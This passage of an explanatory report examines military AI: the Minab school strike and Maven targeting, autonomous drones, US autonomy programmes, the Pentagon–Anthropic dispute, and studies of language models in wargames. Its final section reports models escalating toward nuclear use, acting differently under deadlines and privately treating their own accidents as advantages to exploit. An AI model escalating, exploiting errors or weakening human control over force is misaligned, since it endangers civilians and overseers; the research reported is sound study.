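The Pentagon has not published the findings of its own inquiry, which are known only through officials who spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. According to those officials, the inquiry preliminarily concluded in March that the United States was responsible and that CENTCOM had taken the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. CENTCOM then appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation. In May Cooper told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike. In June Trump said that "nobody did that on purpose" (Lotz 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*).

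Bloomberg published the most detailed account in September 2026, after speaking to more than two dozen current and former officials. They described old intelligence, hurried planning, staff cuts and too much trust in AI. The officials may have had reasons to stress some causes over others. For example, an officer whose staff had lost nine of its ten members would be likely to mention the cuts. But several of their claims match satellite images and earlier reports by other news organisations.

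In the same week, a UN fact-finding mission on Iran reported reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was an American war crime. The laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and the mission concluded that the United States had not done so. It found no evidence of military use of the school, and judged that the building itself was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* adds that the mission believed the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and were reckless about it.

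The mission also reported that the United States had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Officials who spoke to Bloomberg emphasised the old database entry instead. Both accounts could be true, because a report of a commander there would seem more believable if the building was already listed as an IRGC facility. The United States did not answer the mission's requests for information. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the State Department rejected the mission's findings and accused the UN Human Rights Council, which had set up the mission, of anti-American bias.

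These accounts contain no evidence that anyone wanted to kill schoolchildren, so the strike was an unintended engagement. But the UN mission found recklessness, and people can be at fault for harm they did not intend. If commanders did approve records that carried warnings, they accepted a risk of this kind of mistake without knowing where it would occur.

### How one error passed several reviews

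Several reviews offer much less protection when they all depend on the same information. If five reviewers each have an 80 per cent chance of noticing a mistake and use separate evidence, all five will miss only about one mistake in 3,000. But if they all read the same wrong database entry, the last four add almost nothing. During the nuclear false alarms of 1979 and 1980, officers could compare NORAD's warnings with data directly from the sensors. The equivalent at Minab would have been a recent photograph, but it is not clear whether anyone asked for one. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the classification.

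The number of targets also mattered. If reviewers had been right 99.9 per cent of the time, and their mistakes were independent, a list of 1,000 targets would still have had about a 63 per cent chance of including at least one error. To lengthen a list without adding to the total number of mistakes, planners need a lower error rate and usually more time for each target, but in the Iran campaign they had less time for each one.

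A similar mistake happened long before Maven, with no AI involved. In May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The Central Intelligence Agency had meant to target a Yugoslav arms agency nearby but had worked out its address incorrectly. That error also passed through several human reviews, because the databases the military used to check the site still had the embassy at its previous location. One intelligence officer tried to raise doubts, but the attack went ahead.

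### Was AI to blame?

People who blame AI for the Minab strike usually mean that officers trusted it too much. Officials complained to Bloomberg that staff expected the software to catch bad intelligence, and that this expectation replaced some of the checking people might otherwise have done. The officials did not claim that Maven or Claude had independently decided to attack a school.

Others attribute the strike to a familiar kind of human error. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and former military officials told Semafor that people had supplied Maven with old data. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* concluded that a chatbot was not decisive in choosing the target. Ihor Matviyuk, the director of a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that the missile had almost certainly flown to the coordinates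 it was given. He had no inside knowledge of the strike, but his explanation fits the UN mission's finding about the point of impact.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is responsible for data quality. This may settle who is responsible under the contracts, but it doesn't explain why officers thought Maven would do a job that Palantir says it was never meant to do. Someone should have told them what the software did not check. The Army had not told Patriot crews in 2003 about a known weakness in their system either.

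These explanations are compatible. People made the original error and failed to correct it for years, as they had in Belgrade. AI's most likely contribution was making it practical to prepare 1,000 targets so quickly and giving tired staff a reason to believe that a person or a system had checked them. How much difference this made depends on what planners would have done without Maven. The published evidence doesn't show whether they would have attacked fewer sites on the first day and examined each more closely, or drawn the same building from the same database and struck it a little later.

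The Minab strike is strong evidence that a person's approval does not by itself prevent a disaster, since a rule requiring a human decision for every attack would have allowed it. It is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. A weapon that chose its own targets might also have relied on the wrong database entry, but it might instead have used a camera, recognised a school and turned away, or made a different mistake. The strike also did not involve automated forces reacting to each other, as in a flash war.

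The disaster did not slow Maven's expansion. In March 2026, while investigators were still at work, the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, formally made Maven a long-term Pentagon programme and pushed for all the armed services to adopt it by September. The armed forces still had more information than their analysts could read, which was the original reason for Maven, although critics could attribute the expansion to momentum. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credited Maven with identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons for them.

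### Lindsay's argument about orderly institutions

In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), the political scientist Jon Lindsay offered a theory of when military AI is likely to fail. He argued that current AI automates prediction, which he defined broadly as using stored information to fill in what is missing. A program can predict rain, for example, but cannot decide whether you should carry an umbrella, because that depends on how much you mind getting wet. As prediction becomes easier, good data and human judgement become more valuable, because prediction has to be combined with both to be useful.

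Data and judgement in turn depend on institutions, which have to set common standards, keep records up to date and settle disagreements about their goals. Successful companies can often do this, but war makes it harder because enemies deceive each other, conditions change quickly and even people on the same side disagree about their aims. Lindsay therefore expected military AI to work best on stable, well-defined problems. He also warned that armed forces might create more administrative complexity than they could manage.

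Much of what happened at Minab fits Lindsay's argument. The useful information existed, but it was in the wrong system. Maven drew on more than 150 data sources, while the Pentagon was still moving from an old targeting database to a newer one and kept some analysts' notes in a separate tool. The Pentagon also cut the staff who exercised judgement about civilian harm while software was making targets easier to produce. If Lindsay is right, it should have added such staff, because an organisation that can propose ten times as many targets needs more people to question them.

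The case fits less well with Lindsay's emphasis on the disorder of war. The school did not move, and there is no sign that Iran tried to hide it. The database entry had been wrong for about a decade when the war began, and identifying a fixed building with regular satellite coverage is the sort of stable problem that he thought suited automation. The war's main effect was to leave too little time to find the error.

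Poor data did not stop the Pentagon from using Maven. Lindsay discussed eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, and thought war could meet one of them, tolerance for error, more easily than the rest. Commanders often accept that some bombs will hit the wrong place. That tolerance may allow armed forces to keep using AI where it makes serious mistakes, particularly when civilians in another country suffer the consequences.

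A single failure cannot fully test the theory, because almost any targeting mistake involves some lapse in data or judgement. A better test would compare the error rate for Iranian targets whose records had been checked recently with the rate for those whose records were old. The Pentagon may have the data to do this, but it has not published any.

Since the strike, Palantir has built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target and look for inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. Software that compared every record with a recent photograph might well have detected the football field at Minab. But such software could also give officers in a future war another reason to assume that the intelligence has already been checked.

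## The build-up of autonomous forces, 2020 to 2026

Under Maven, people chose the targets, at least formally. In Ukraine, radio jamming gave both armies a practical reason to let a drone finish an attack without its pilot. The United States, China and Russia have since expanded their plans for autonomous forces, and enough information about the American expansion is public to check it for signs of momentum.

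### How jamming cut off the pilot

Small first-person-view (FPV) drones have become one of the main weapons of the war in Ukraine. Each carries an explosive charge and a camera, and its pilot steers it into the target while watching the video through goggles. The pilot needs one radio link to send commands and another to receive the video.

Jamming works best at the end of the flight, when the drone most needs its pilot. The strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the pilot's transmitter is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is on a vehicle 100 metres from it, the jammer's signal is 10,000 times stronger at the drone. The drone also has to fly low to attack, so hills or buildings may block its link to the pilot. If the pilot loses the video feed a few seconds before impact, even a slow vehicle can get away.

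Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo-Ukrainian War* (2025) that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. The failure rate depended on the part of the front and the pilot's skill, and jamming was only one cause.

Engineers tried several remedies for jamming. Changing the radio frequency helps until the enemy adapts its jammers. A drone can also trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which carries commands and video and cannot be jammed. The pilot keeps control until impact, but the spool adds weight and the cable can snag or break. With on-board tracking, the pilot marks the target on the screen while the link still works. Software on the drone then looks for the same pattern in each new video frame and steers towards it, so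 losing the link matters much less.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous tracking raised drones' success rate from 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent. These are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, but they explain the technology's appeal. Suppose a drone costs $500 and tracking equipment adds $100. At a 15 per cent success rate without tracking, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. At 75 per cent with tracking, each hit costs $800.

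A drone is an autonomous weapon if its software can search an area, recognise a tank and attack it without a person's approval. A drone that only follows a target its pilot has marked is not, because a person selected the target. Both can use the same camera and processor.

Fibre-optic drones solved the problem of jamming without autonomy, because pilots controlled them through a cable. But each of these drones needs its own pilot, while autonomous software could eventually let one person launch dozens.

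### The evidence for autonomous attacks

The best-known claim of an autonomous attack comes from Libya. In March 2021 a UN Panel of Experts reported that forces allied to the government in Tripoli had used drones and other weapons against retreating troops the year before. The panel described one of these weapons, a small Turkish loitering munition called the Kargu-2, as a lethal autonomous weapon programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. News reports turned this into the first case of a robot deciding by itself to kill someone.

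The panel's report is good evidence that the Kargu-2 was in Libya. But the panel did not explain how it knew which mode the operators had used, and it did not attribute any particular death to an autonomous attack. The manufacturer, STM, said the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

*AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) says that armed forces had already used autonomous weapons to kill in Ukraine. It cites the journalist David Hambling, who reported that a Ukrainian company, Saker, had told him its drones had carried out autonomous attacks on a small scale. Saker makes the drones, so it has commercial reasons to make such a claim. The paper acknowledges that companies and governments are often vague about what their weapons can do and whether anyone has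 used the autonomous modes.

Russia's Lancet loitering munition uses a processor made by the American company Nvidia to track targets. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that another Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Investigators can identify a processor in a drone's wreckage, but they cannot determine from it whether a person chose the target on that flight. The use of automatic tracking in Ukraine is well established. Attacks in which software also chose the target probably occurred, but nobody has published reliable figures for how many there were or how often they went wrong.

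### From Replicator to a new command

In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems in the air, on land and at sea within two years. It was meant to offset China's advantage in numbers. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the plan fell short. Some of the systems were unfinished when the Pentagon chose them. In exercises, software often failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. The Switchblade 600, a loitering munition that the programme bought widely, cost roughly $100,000 per unit and performed poorly under jamming.

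Like Replicator, an earlier US plan for uncrewed forces missed its dates. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that Congress ordered the Pentagon in 2001 to make a third of its long-range strike aircraft uncrewed by 2010 and a third of its ground combat vehicles uncrewed by 2015, but the Pentagon met neither target.

The Pentagon transferred Replicator's work to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) under Special Operations Command and gave it less than two years to deliver a reliable fleet. In January 2026 Hegseth issued a strategy for speeding up military AI. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes the strategy's order to find and remove "bureaucratic barriers" and its plan to use AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

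Hegseth's strategy also required officials to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not behave quite as its users intend. Competitors in the racing models cut precautions for much the same reason. The strategy did not repeal the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which still required testing and senior review.

In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which a person initiates each action to ones in which AI initiates actions and a person monitors them. The chapter says the speed of war and the progress of rivals "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", but it does not order anyone to build them. The doctrine also warns against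 relying too heavily on AI, holds commanders responsible for the results and gives more attention to protecting civilians. A presidential memorandum later gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons.

The organisation of autonomous forces changed too. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported in July that Hegseth had ordered a single office to oversee uncrewed systems. The office took charge of the DAWG and the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. A one-year effort called Project Agincourt will prepare for the new command (*Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, Military Times, 2026).

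Hegseth said that realistic exercises and, where possible, combat would show which systems to expand. Parnas thought that software became dependable through this kind of use.

Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, lists the dates that Agincourt's leaders set in a memo of 30 November:

- By 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct them on career fields for robotics.
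- By 31 December 2026, confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers.
- By 7 January 2027, nominate a commander.
- By 1 October 2027, bring the command to its initial operating capability.

Accounts differ on how much of the plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command needs a new law. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon plans Autonomous Warfare Command, needs Congress* says that Congress must approve the command before it can be created, and Vincent also says that it needs authority in law. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create it under an existing statute if he notifies Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. National Law Review's account seems better supported because it cites the statute and a precedent. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and special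 powers over budgets and purchasing may need a law. If Congress does not act, the November memo's fallback is for the defense secretary to delegate powers he already has.

### How much money is involved

For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested about $55 billion under the DAWG's name, up from roughly $225 million a year earlier, according to Fox News' *Pentagon Request Jumps From $225M To $55B For Drones*. This increase of more than 200 times is misleading, because the new figure covers purchases, research, training and maintenance across the armed services. The 2026 request already included $13.4 billion for autonomy under other headings, so the real increase was probably closer to fourfold. *Trump's FY27 Budget Proposal Includes $1.5T for Pentagon* (Edwards, 2026) gives a broader total of more than $74 billion for drones and defences against them, three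 times the 2026 level.

Congress may not approve all the money the administration requested for autonomous systems. The administration put about $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defence plan in a separate bill, and *Pentagon Weighs Cutting Legacy Weapons to Fund Drones* (Smith, 2026) reports that a large share of that sum was for autonomous systems. In June Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defence appropriations subcommittee, said such a bill was "not an option". His Democratic counterpart, Chris Coons, later said Congress was out of time to pass one, according to a news summary in Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*.

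In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee recommended about $92 billion above the regular request for priorities that included drones and munitions. It argued that these needed steady annual increases as well as one-off payments. Annual funding would create more lasting dependence than one-off payments, because companies could build factories expecting orders every year.

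Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in June that if the separate bill failed, he would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to protect drone funding. Hughes's account of armed forces and their existing equipment would instead predict cuts to drones to protect the conventional weapons.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The drive for faster adoption also led to a dispute with Anthropic, whose model Claude was part of Maven. The company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a summary of a later court opinion, reports that in January Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and the company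 refused. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered the company's products removed within 180 days.

Amodei argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that a person should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for every lawful purpose. There is a serious argument for this, since an unelected company would otherwise limit what the armed forces may do. But the dispute also shows how a government can remove a safeguard by changing the terms on which it buys software, without changing any weapons policy.

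Two courts reached different results because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in California called one designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered authorised. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter.

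Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies cannot maintain safeguards if the Pentagon can punish them for any it dislikes (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was still pending on 20 November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant it. That same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's products were "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

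Anthropic's refusal, like Google's in 2018, did not stop the work. Hiebert reports that OpenAI agreed a deal with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic lost its place, and that xAI is also supplying a model. OpenAI's security chief said that nobody could build its models into a weapon because the contract kept them in data centres, but a model in a data centre could still help to choose a weapon's targets.

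Language-model companies have little control over small attack drones. Shield AI, which makes the autonomous V-Bat aircraft, specifies a processor capable of 100 trillion operations a second. Simmons-Edler and colleagues compare this with the American limit on chip exports, which then began at 4,800 trillion. If a chip with about a fiftieth of the restricted performance is enough, neither export controls nor one AI company's refusal will stop such drones from spreading.

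### China and Russia

Outsiders know much less about the Chinese and Russian programmes. In 2020, the Chinese government officially made "intelligentization", its word for adopting AI and related technology, part of its military modernisation, with a target date of 2035, according to the Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*. According to Hiebert, a Georgetown University study of thousands of Chinese military procurement requests since 2022 found prototypes of AI for piloting combat vehicles, tracking ships, and identifying and striking targets on land, at sea and in space. These requests show what Chinese officers want, but not how many systems work or how much freedom they would have in combat.

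The Georgetown researchers also suggest that China's leaders want automation partly because they distrust their own generals, more than half of whom have lost their posts in purges since 2022. If so, the leaders want these weapons partly to control their own army, a motive that the security dilemma does not explain and American restraint would not remove.

Russia has learned mainly from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine created a separate branch for uncrewed systems in 2024, and Russia formed its own the following year. At a UN debate in 2023, a Russian diplomat said that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". The war gives Russia a strong reason to adopt autonomy, but it also uses up drones and electronics that Russia might otherwise save for a larger force. Neither government publishes a budget for autonomous weapons that can be reliably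 compared with US spending.

### Signs of programme momentum

Momentum should leave traces before anyone tries to cancel a programme. The table lists six that an outsider can check for the United States.

| Sign | Situation in early December 2026 | Present? |
|---|---|---|
| Large budget lines | The Pentagon has requested about $55 billion, but Congress has not settled the final amount | Partly |
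| A command of its own | Hegseth has announced one and set a date of October 2027 | Not yet |
| Career fields | The armed services are beginning to create them | Beginning |
| Influential suppliers | Company founders are advising on the future of war | Yes |
| Supporting doctrine | The 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates greater autonomy | Yes |
| Fewer testers | The Pentagon cut its independent testing office by about half in 2025 | Yes |

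The new career fields matter because they create officers whose promotion depends on autonomous weapons. The Army has gone further than the other services. On 1 October its acting secretary ordered a new command for autonomous systems, new units in several branches and faster delivery of autonomous artillery and combat vehicles by the 2028 fiscal year.

Supplier influence is clearest in Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future warfare. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* names its leaders as Elon Musk of SpaceX, Palmer Luckey of the autonomous weapons maker Anduril, and the former politician Newt Gingrich. Their report is due on 28 January 2027. Three watchdog groups have sued the Pentagon over the project's secrecy and possible conflicts of interest. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026) reports that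 a judge issued an order on 23 November to preserve the project's records but has not decided the case. MITRE, the non-profit company running the study, says participation gives nobody an advantage in winning contracts.

The people who want autonomous weapons may also gain more influence over how they are tested. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it dedicated career fields, its own budget line and authority over operational testing. Working closely with testers could help engineers correct faults quickly, but an organisation whose importance depends on autonomous weapons would then help to judge whether they were ready.

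Hegseth has openly said that he wants the change to be hard to reverse, arguing in remarks quoted by The Vanguard USA that "lasting change must be anchored in military command structures". He is trying to overcome the armed services' attachment to older weapons, so what critics call lock-in is partly a way to counter the momentum of existing programmes.

Other arrangements allow for programmes to be ended or cut. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Orders Creation of Anti-Drone Task Force* says the task force that took over Replicator's counter-drone work has an initial mandate of 36 months, followed by a review of whether to continue. The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes Agincourt's leaders as promising that competitions, exercises and combat results will decide which systems they expand and which they cut. These promises will be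 more credible once the Pentagon has cut a system with powerful supporters.

None of the signs proves that the programme would continue without its original reasons, because those reasons still hold. China's forces are still growing, the war in Ukraine has shown the value of cheap drones, and Iranian drones have forced the United States and its allies to use up expensive interceptors. A government that followed the evidence might also spend more. The decision to expand the effort after Replicator's failures is suggestive, but officials could reasonably have thought that the idea was sound and the execution poor. The evidence would be stronger if the budget kept growing even after cheap defences had made drone swarms ineffective, or after Washington and Beijing had agreed to limit them.

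### What the Pentagon says in its defence

When Bloomberg asked about the new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official replied that a human was "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI did not select or strike targets by itself. The claim about AI can be true even though ships carry the Phalanx gun, which can fire automatically without AI. The official's reply describes current practice, but the doctrine's chapter on the future allows for something different. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain, much as Hawley did about Patriot, that "human in the loop" increasingly means someone who only presses a button.

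A robot that carries ammunition to the front or brings back the wounded can save soldiers' lives without ever having to choose a target. Uncrewed weapons can also spare the pilots and crews who would otherwise make the most dangerous attacks. The Belfer Center report adds that AI may misidentify fewer targets, detect civilians who have entered an area and pause an attack.

On-board tracking seems to make drones hit the chosen target more often, but the strike on Minab showed that an accurate weapon can still hit a wrongly chosen target. The Belfer report presents most of its claims about protecting civilians as possibilities. Testing them would require comparing mistaken attacks by autonomous weapons with mistaken attacks by people in similar conditions, and no armed force has published such a comparison.

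### Does autonomy make war easier to start?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who research AI and neuroscience, argue that autonomous weapons could make wars more frequent even if they work well, obey the laws of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers do. Voters turn against a war partly because their own soldiers die in it. If machines replace many of those soldiers, leaders face less opposition to fighting. Improving the weapons would make this problem worse.

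A powerful state could use autonomous forces to invade a weak one with little protest at home. The weaker side, unable to kill many enemy soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination. Two powerful states might accept more small clashes between their machines, any of which could grow into a larger war.

Total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people, because there could be more wars. If autonomous weapons reduced the number of people killed in an average war by 40 per cent, the total would still rise if the number of wars increased by more than about 67 per cent. Nobody can estimate well how much these weapons would change either the deaths per war or the number of wars.

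American drone strikes offer some support for the argument that governments use force more readily when their own troops are not at risk. The United States carried out about 400 strikes in Pakistan between 2004 and 2018 without declaring war or risking pilots. Without drones, it might have used raids or cruise missiles, or done nothing. Those drones were remotely controlled, so the effect does not depend on autonomy, but autonomy might strengthen it because a government would no longer need a trained crew for every aircraft.

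Casualties are also only one restraint on leaders, along with money, higher oil prices and the fear of retaliation. Christopher Gelpi, Peter Feaver and Jason Reifler found in *Success Matters* (2005) that Americans tolerated deaths in Iraq more readily when they expected to win. Russia has continued its war in Ukraine despite enormous losses, which suggests that casualties only weakly restrain a government that voters cannot easily remove. The argument therefore applies most strongly to democracies, where public opposition can end a war.

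The country under attack may also have autonomous weapons. Cheap drones have helped Ukraine resist a larger army and inflict heavy losses on advancing Russian forces. If such weapons help defenders more than attackers, they could discourage some invasions even while making others politically easier. Lin-Greenberg's wargames also suggest that clashes between machines may be easier to contain.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues do not think a complete ban is likely. They propose that armed forces use autonomous weapons only alongside a substantial human presence on the battlefield, and that governments disclose where they deploy them and how much autonomy they allow. The first proposal is uncomfortable because it is partly meant to keep some soldiers in danger so that their leaders will hesitate. Commanders would have to explain to soldiers' families why they had not sent machines instead.

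## Language models in simulated wars and nuclear decisions, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon was testing five large language models as military planners in a simulated conflict. An officer involved said the armed forces could start using such a model very soon. Researchers outside government gave such models roles in wargames to learn what the models would do in a serious crisis.

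### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of the same model each run a fictional country. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy could send messages and choose up to three actions from a list ranging from trade talks to an all-out nuclear attack. The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama-2-Chat, all of which are now several generations old. They also tested a version of GPT-4 without the extra training that teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and avoid harm. Each model played ten games from each of three starting points: a calm world, a recent invasion and a recent cyberattack.

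The researchers measured escalation by scoring each action, from −2 for a conciliatory step to 4 for military posturing, 28 for conventional violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. They then averaged each day's total across the eight countries. GPT-3.5's average rose the most, from about 10 to 26 in the calm scenario. No model de-escalated significantly in any scenario, and all of them built up their forces. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 per cent of the actions of GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat in the calm scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never ordered one. The base version of GPT-4 chose them about 7 per cent of the time, and once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

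The score partly reflects how many actions a model took. In the calm world, GPT-4 averaged about 10 without taking any violent actions, while Llama-2-Chat averaged about 4 despite taking some violent actions and a few nuclear ones. GPT-4 scored higher largely because it took roughly three times as many actions. The counts of violent and nuclear actions are therefore a better measure of how dangerous a model was than the score.

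These games had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and gave them a fictional crisis near Taiwan. An American carrier group faces many small Chinese militia boats, and each team recommends rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfires and kills some of the Chinese crews, and the team plans a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played through the same crisis by writing out an imaginary team's discussion, with 80 games for each set-up.

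Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 ten and GPT-4o nine. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon select targets. The models were poor at imitating different people. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated teams hardly ever argued.

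Half the teams heard that the AI weapon was highly accurate and half heard that it was not, but this had no detectable effect on the experts or any of the models. With only 48 human teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Still, the result does not support the expectation that commanders will adjust their trust in a weapon to its test results.

*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) used the Taiwan crisis again but removed the list of actions, so the models gave their advice as free text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and four OpenAI models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o each answered the same prompt in 20 separate simulations. The researchers compared every pair of answers on a scale from 0, for identical texts, to about 1, for unrelated ones. In their trials, replacing words with synonyms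 scored 0.08 on average and changing the meaning scored 0.37.

Each of the five models gave answers that differed from one another in much more than wording. GPT-4 was the least consistent. The researchers then turned off the randomness that normally varies a model's answers and reworded the question without changing its meaning. For most of the models, the rewording could alter the advice more than the randomness had. Two officers who phrased the same question slightly differently might therefore receive different plans.

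### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested much newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games with 329 turns in total.

On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intended action and chose its actual one, which could be different. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options: eight concessions, the largest being complete surrender, a return to the starting positions, and 21 steps of escalation from diplomatic protests to a nuclear attack on cities. A side won outright if it gained enough territory. In some scenarios the game ended at a fixed deadline, when the side holding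 more territory won.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Most extreme step it chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | Threatening to destroy cities |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | Final warning before an all-out nuclear attack |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | All-out nuclear attack |

The table leaves out the games in which a model played itself. GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. Without one it was restrained, and its opponents learned that they could safely push it back, but with one it reached the level of nuclear use in every game. A test without deadlines would have made it look much safer than it was. However, the deadlines came with different stories, including one in which defeat meant the end of the regime, so Payne could not fully separate the effects of time and story.

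After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only about a quarter of the time. In more than 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

Payne also built accidents into the game. A move at the nuclear level had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of being carried out one to three steps higher than the player chose, and the opponent could not tell it was a mistake. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear attacks happened this way. In one, it had ordered several smaller strikes, which its written reasoning described as "strictly limited to military targets". In several games, a model's private reasoning treated the alarm caused by its own accident as an advantage to exploit. Leaders in a real crisis may also be tempted to exploit an accident, although India publicly admitted its mistake two days after it accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan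 in 2022.

The most striking result, that 95 per cent of the games involved the use of nuclear weapons, may be an overestimate. The figure counts every game in which a player reached the step called "limited nuclear use" or a higher one. Two of the higher steps are threats to attack cities, which a player could make without having used a nuclear weapon.

### A larger test with single questions

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short scenarios instead of a game. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios. About half concern a crisis involving a nuclear-armed state. The rest deal with arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and deciding whether to start one. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by changing the country that the model was advising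 and adding sentences to the text. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 answers.

In a crisis, a model could recommend no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of every model's answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

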